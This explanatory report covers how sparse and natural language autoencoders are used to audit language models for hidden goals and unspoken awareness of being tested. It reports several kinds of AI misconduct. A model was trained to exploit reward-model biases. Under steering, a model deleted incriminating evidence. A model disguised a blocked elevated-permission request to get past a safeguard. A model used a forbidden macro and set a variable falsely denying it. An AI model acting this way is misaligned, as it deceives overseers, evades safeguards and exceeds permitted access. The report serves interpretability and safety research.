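This is closer to finding a goal than most AuditBench tests are, because one aim explains dozens of otherwise unrelated behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that when auditors succeeded in earlier work on this model, they relied crucially on access to its training data.

Anthropic's agent succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Repetition alone helps a great deal. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

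$$1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 75\%.$$

But someone then has to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to the agent's success. The agent may be less successful on other models, because the researchers tested it on a model they had also used while developing it. It also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation. Human auditors might not have this trouble, so the tools that would help them most may be different.

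### Does the autoencoder act as a search engine?

The interpretability result depended on the autoencoder's training data. The agent could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with one trained on text without those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the concern that a sparse autoencoder may essentially be a complicated way to search for incriminating training data. The search would work like this:

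1. The auditor asks for an omelette recipe, and the model adds chocolate.
2. The auditor finds a latent that is unusually active on the answer.
3. The auditor opens the passages from the training text that activate the latent most.
4. These turn out to be documents about the biases of reward models.

On this account, the auditor learns about the aim by reading the documents, and the latent only helps the auditor find them. A plain search can work even better. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents access only to the model's pre-training text, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

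The comparison with a search engine seems partly right, but an auditor using text search has to guess which words to look for, while a search through latents starts from the model's own activations. A text search would show only that the documents exist. If the same latent is active on the documents and on the omelette recipe, the model represents something that they have in common.

A missing latent could also explain the failure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that autoencoders trained without the documents don't learn clear features for this concept. The concept may be too rare in their training text to get a latent. Researchers could test this by training an autoencoder without the documents, then including them in the text used to label its latents. If a suitable latent appeared, the labelling text would have lacked only the right examples; otherwise, the autoencoder would have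 failed to learn the concept.

Either way, the auditor needs the relevant text before training the autoencoder. A developer may have it, but an outside auditor of an open model usually doesn't. Even a developer may fail to find it, because the data responsible for a flaw may be extremely rare, or no specific data may be responsible, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Goal misgeneralisation can arise without any specific data being responsible, as it did in the CoinRun agent.

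### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text rather than as a list of latents. It consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives an activation $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $t$ of up to about 500 tokens.
- The **reconstructor** reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, $\hat h(t)$.

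Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(t) \rVert^2.$$

This is the same error that a sparse autoencoder minimises, but the information has to pass through text instead of a few active latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstructor's estimate is closer to $h$.

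At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(t)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

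where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Training on the summaries brought this to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions therefore still miss between 20% and 40% of the variance, and a flaw could be in the part they miss.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code in which, for example, the order of the sentences carried information. To check, the researchers shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

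Researchers can test whether a description matters to the model's behaviour by editing it. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced references to the rabbit with references to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference:

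$$\Delta = \hat h(t_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(t_{\text{original}}).$$

With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd. Even when it worked, it didn't show that the description was complete or correct.

### Comparing both methods without the planted documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploits reward-model biases and trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that didn't include the documents about the Oxford study. Both used activations from the same layer, just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the earlier research on the audited model.

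Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, then used the NLA to describe activations across the answer. In some descriptions, the habit appeared as a case of "known reward model biases".

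The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help, with or without access to the training data. It had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but agents found none for exploiting reward models, so an auditor could use it to learn what the model does but not why. The NLA, by contrast, helped agents connect the habits to a common aim but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

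The NLA had an advantage in this comparison because it started as a copy of the flawed model, which had read the documents. The autoencoder had no such knowledge to draw on. The advantage is legitimate, since an auditor with access to a model's weights can always copy the model, but "trained on generic text" describes only the NLA's additional training.

It also makes a success harder to interpret. When a description mentions reward-model bias, the activation may contain that idea, or the verbaliser may have supplied it from its own memory of the documents. Giving the same verbaliser activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would be a useful control. If its descriptions still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbaliser. If they didn't, the NLA would have shown that the flawed model represents the idea, but not that the model was using it when it wrote the recipe.

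The grading may also have slightly favoured the NLA. The researchers added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the previous grader had undervalued it. They adjusted the grader until it agreed with their own marks on 22 reports, then used it unchanged for all the runs. The rule seems reasonable, since an audit without training data has to rely on other evidence, but it makes the results harder to compare with those from 2025, as do the changes to the agent and its tools.

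The choice of layer also mattered. NLAs trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who had chosen that layer would have had much the same difficulty as one using the sparse autoencoder, and in a real audit nobody would know which layer to choose.

The NLA raised the success rate when agents had the full training data, but gave no benefit when they had only the pre-training text, because plain search already worked so well. Agents did better with the pre-training text alone, apparently because those with the full data assumed that the flaw came from later training and spent their time searching that data. Noisy tools had similarly made the search worse in AuditBench.

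### False claims in NLA descriptions

The main drawback of NLAs is that their descriptions include invented details. For the couplet about the rabbit, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a source that the passage never mentioned.

Most false claims were at least related to the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's broad themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim from a description also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, so more training of this kind may not solve the problem.

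An auditor can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but cannot check a claim about the model's intentions this way. The researchers tested accuracy only on claims about the text. This limitation matters for audits and for other uses of NLAs, such as looking for signs that a model recognises it is being tested.

A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from the activation with a fixed calculation, so unlike the verbaliser, it can't add a quotation or infer a motive. Its labels may be wrong, but an auditor can check them against the passages they were based on. With the verbaliser, an auditor has no way to see which part of an activation led to a particular sentence.

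NLAs also take far more computing power. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so it is impractical to run on every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor could use a sparse autoencoder to scan a long record and an NLA to examine the most unusual passages, although the scan would miss anything for which the autoencoder had no latent.

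### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether such tools help to explain unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated system searched models' answers for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to see what would change it. It measured the effect by sampling 30 answers to each version of a prompt. In one example, a Gemma model made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that some parameter names had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

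An agent then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of these tools improved the predictions over reading the conversation alone. This held for the two models studied and three families of predicting agent, even after several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

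The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, the NLA's description suggested that the model was generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the output left out what mattered or misled the agent. The output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the conversation, but almost never identified that part of the prompt as the cause.

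Unlike in an open-ended audit, the agent in this task already knows the behaviour and has a possible cause to consider. A tool that adds nothing here could still draw attention to a flaw that nobody had noticed. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal representations. Still, an auditor who finds a suspicious latent or description should treat it as a hypothesis about the cause, and can often test it by changing the prompt and sampling the model again.

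## Use in safety assessments of frontier models

Developers have also used sparse autoencoders to examine models they were about to release, in which nobody had planted a flaw. Anthropic describes this work in its system cards, which it publishes with each new model to report how it tested the model. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind studies described so far were research projects rather than pre-release checks.

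Much of Anthropic's work concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, it may behave worse in ordinary use.

### What changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5

During training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more and more often that it was being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) notes that models rarely do anything harmful after saying this. Discarding those transcripts would correct for this only if the model always said when it suspected a test, so the researchers looked for awareness that it didn't express.

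They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, and checked that it fitted other snapshots about as well. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model, ranking latents by how much their average activation rose, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. Their prompts included "honeypots", invented scenarios in which an AI agent could benefit from doing something wrong. Other scenarios tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or commit a financial crime. Four latents stood out:

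| Label | What the latent responds to or promotes |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | Responds to false statements and invented terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" |
| Fictional content and entities | Promotes "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text | Responds to boilerplate and nonsense; promotes "lorem", from the standard placeholder text |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Responds to discussions of AI safety and sites such as LessWrong |

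The latent for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on the honeypots and the research-sabotage scenarios. On the honeypots, the researchers measured latents only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise. Latents barely changed on ordinary documents, and most of the changes on ordinary chats concerned the chat format.

The full rankings are harder to interpret than these four examples suggest. The latent that rose most on the financial-crime scenarios was for sexual roleplay, and the top ten for various scenarios included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in structured data. The researchers picked out the four latents as interesting and then labelled them themselves, whereas a language model labelled most of the others.

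A method that doesn't use a sparse autoencoder supports their reading. Let $\ell_{\text{final}}$ be the final model's scores for the possible next tokens and $\ell_{\text{earlier}}$ the scores of an earlier model. Sampling from

$$\ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}})$$

with a positive $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever has changed between the two. On the honeypots, this made the model call the scenario a test more often, and often sooner.

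The researchers found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that rose. They caution that this doesn't rule out strategic deception.

### Suppressing awareness of the test

If a model behaves well because it thinks it is in a test, removing that belief should make it behave worse. To test this without changing the scenario, the researchers suppressed one direction at a time by steering against it at every token. Ten of the directions came from latents, including the four above and one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four were differences between the model's activations on two prompts, such as those on a prompt introducing a fictional scenario minus those on one introducing a real scenario.

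| Scenarios | Model mentions a test, without suppression | Misaligned actions, without suppression | Misaligned actions, with the most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but many caused little or no misbehaviour. Ten random latents at the same strength reduced the mentions by less and caused no misaligned actions, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the honeypot result. The increase on research sabotage is much weaker evidence, because it is one to a few responses out of 50.

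In one honeypot, the model learned that it had been leaking a company's techniques to students and that it could delete the evidence without the deletion being recorded. It normally refused to do so, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the evidence. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. However, the model also deleted the evidence without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have just impaired the model's reasoning.

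In longer conversations with an auditing agent, suppressing the latent for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of bad behaviour more than suppressing random latents did. In one conversation, the model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", while admitting that this broke the rules. In most of these failures, the model went along with a harmful instruction or a leading scenario. The researchers saw no sign that it was pursuing a harmful goal of its own.

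Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. But even with that recognition suppressed, the final model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, so recognising tests didn't account for all of its improvement.

### Why the result is hard to interpret

A latent that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" could be useful outside tests, for example by helping a model recognise a phishing email. Suppressing it could then make the model easier to exploit, even if the model's behaviour never depended on whether it was being watched. Similarly, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suggests that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real conversations. thezvi thinks this should be fairly easy to test.

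Another problem is that steering may change activations more than a realistic prompt would. In later experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used steering vectors a quarter as long as the average activation. Suppose the average length is 100 and an activation has a component of 4 along the chosen direction. Suppression subtracts 25, which leaves −21, whereas a realistic prompt might only bring the component close to zero. The model may never reach −21 on its own, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it acts when it believes a situation is real.

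Good behaviour is also ambiguous when researchers steer a model to suppress its awareness of being tested, because the model may still recognise the test. thezvi notes that steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it mentioned a test but had much less effect on some measures of unspoken awareness.

The researchers also checked whether the four latents predicted Sonnet 4.5's behaviour without any steering. They used an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved often enough to compare good and bad responses, and took ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Their activity on the prompts alone was an even weaker predictor. Awareness may affect whether the model behaves well, but these latents explain little of the variation in its behaviour.

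### Changes to training and testing

Anthropic changed how it trained its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, partly because of these findings. It removed the types of training data and environments it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness, and never trained the model on scenarios resembling the honeypots. This is the clearest case of evidence from a sparse autoencoder contributing to a change in training. Anyone reading the transcripts could also see that Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned tests, so the latents weren't the only reason for the change.

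The change only partly worked. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the final model mentioned them about as often. Suppression changed Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. In the auditing conversations, random latents produced some of the same effect. On tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving a user, some of the chosen directions improved the model's behaviour, and random directions sometimes changed the scores as much. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness mattered less in Opus 4.5, although it had used different directions and tests on Sonnet 4.5.

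The researchers also checked whether Opus 4.5 was deliberately doing badly on tests of practical biology. Steering against evaluation awareness or refusal did not significantly change its scores, so they found no evidence of deliberate underperformance.

Models' statements that they are being tested have been enough on their own to change which tests Anthropic trusts. It no longer treats the blackmail, research-sabotage and financial-crime scenarios as its main evidence about how its models behave as agents. According to a passage quoted by Willison, it withheld the full results of a similar set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised them as tests.

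### Measuring unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

By 2026, Anthropic was also using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for test awareness that a model didn't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied one to Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions did.

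More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested on 10 of the 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being in a test. In one blackmail transcript, the model decided against blackmail without voicing any suspicion, but an NLA description suggested that the model thought the scenario was designed to manipulate it.

The researchers used 5% as a rough threshold because the method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate for ordinary coding could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so a test that only just exceeded 5% would be weak evidence of awareness.

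These percentages aren't the model's own estimates of the chance that it is in a test. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 1% chance of counting as aware, the share of aware transcripts would be

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%,$$

but sampling ten tokens instead would give about 10%. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands.

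The measure is more useful for comparisons. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, the share of transcripts flagged for evaluation awareness fell or stayed the same on every test, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the measure as expected, but this check is less convincing because the NLA read the same activations the researchers had altered.

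A simpler option would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question could lead the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### The language-switching fault

NLAs have also helped trace a fault to its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian or Arabic. In one case, a distressed user wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room while they sat drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. An NLA description mentioned Russian at the word "next", before the user mentioned vodka. A sparse autoencoder latent for Russia became active at the same word. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

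(The card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), calls this tool an activation oracle. It wrote free descriptions instead of answering questions, though, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later presented the same investigation as a use of NLAs.)

The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, each with a different language. Well before the model switched, the language it would switch to appeared repeatedly in the NLA's descriptions, while other foreign languages hardly ever did. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language.

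This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, which would have taught the model to guess that language from faint clues. They searched the training data and found examples of this.

This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, because the description led to a specific, correct prediction about the data. Neither account reports retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would show more directly that those examples caused the behaviour. The NLA suggested the explanation, which the Russia latent supported. The researchers doubt they would have thought to ask a question-answering tool whether the model believed the user was Russian.

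### Latents for deception in real transcripts

During Opus 4.5's assessment, an auditing agent gave the model fake search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention them and gave a cheerful summary of progress in the field. To find out why, the researchers used an autoencoder with about 3 million latents. A latent for prompt injections (instructions or false information planted to manipulate a model) was active on the search results. Latents for ignoring prompt injections and for "holding back one's true thoughts" were active just before the reply.

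The researchers found the same combination in several transcripts from the model's training. Anthropic had trained the model to ignore suspected injections, often without mentioning them, so this part of the behaviour was largely intended. But the model seemed to represent its silence as hiding something from the user. Anthropic considered this undesirable and called for more research on how it trains models to resist injections.

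The same autoencoder had a latent for fraud and deception that was active in harmless roleplay. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had classified the roleplay as deceptive or had only been checking whether it was.

Another case shows how such latents can mislead an auditor. A tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491. Latents related to bugs and deception led the researchers to suspect that the model meant to deceive. However, an attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier answer influenced the reply more than the tool's output did. Latents for deception and mistakes became active after the model had given the answer, so it probably noticed the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive anyone.

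The 2026 findings on Claude Mythos Preview are more worrying. When a safeguard blocked an earlier version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions, the model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that latents for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during this and similar episodes. Anthropic concluded that these earlier versions knew their actions were deceptive, even where their reasoning was ambiguous. According to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, the researchers also used attribution to identify which latents had a causal effect.

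Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, especially since the model had acknowledged that the block was justified. But the latents could also have been active because the commands looked like something an intruder would write. Running similar commands with the user's permission would help distinguish these explanations.

NLAs revealed something similar in another Mythos Preview transcript. The model had been told not to use macros, but it used one and set a variable stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model meant to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model never mentioned a grader.

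Anthropic has since made a similar claim about a released model. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says its interpretability analyses indicate that when Mythos 5 occasionally takes destructive actions, it knows they are transgressive.

### How the tools now divide the work

Sparse autoencoders have become one of several tools in these assessments:

| Tool | Main use |
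|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder latents | Searching many transcripts for chosen concepts, and comparing snapshots |
| Directions from contrasting prompts, including linear probes | Detecting or suppressing a concept that researchers have already named |
| Natural language autoencoders | Suggesting explanations for a puzzling transcript |
| Activation oracles | Answering a specific question about an activation |
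| Attribution graphs | Tracing how the model produced a particular output |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness, then used contrasting pairs of texts to find sparse autoencoder latents for them. They monitored those latents on a fraction of the transcripts from later training and had Claude pick out the most concerning cases. Anthropic kept this procedure for Opus 4.7. The procedure searches for concepts chosen in advance, so it makes little use of a sparse autoencoder's ability to reveal unexpected ones.

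One group of evaluation-awareness latents was active for genuine reasons in about one in every 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. The researchers used these transcripts to identify a few kinds of training environment that made the model suspicious. In one, they had written the model's side of a long, increasingly emotional conversation to teach it not to be drawn into flattering the user. The model usually voiced its suspicion, so a text search might have found many of the same transcripts.

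Researchers now often use NLAs rather than sparse autoencoders to suggest explanations, but sparse autoencoders and linear probes are more likely to be fast enough to run on every token during training. Latents are also useful for checking NLA descriptions, as in the Russian example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the two generally agreed, although the descriptions were often too specific for a latent to confirm.

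### Outside checks

Nearly all of these findings come from Anthropic's researchers, who built the tools and chose which examples to publish. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments without access to the models' weights.

The UK AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, which fits Anthropic's account of the change in training. Its tests of Opus 4.6 also support the view that the model is good at telling tests from real use. These outside tests of behaviour give some support to the claims about evaluation awareness, but they don't confirm what any latent represents.

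Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had early access to two versions of Opus 4.6. It found no serious misalignment, but Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo didn't think its results would provide much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. According to Anthropic, Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment of the model.
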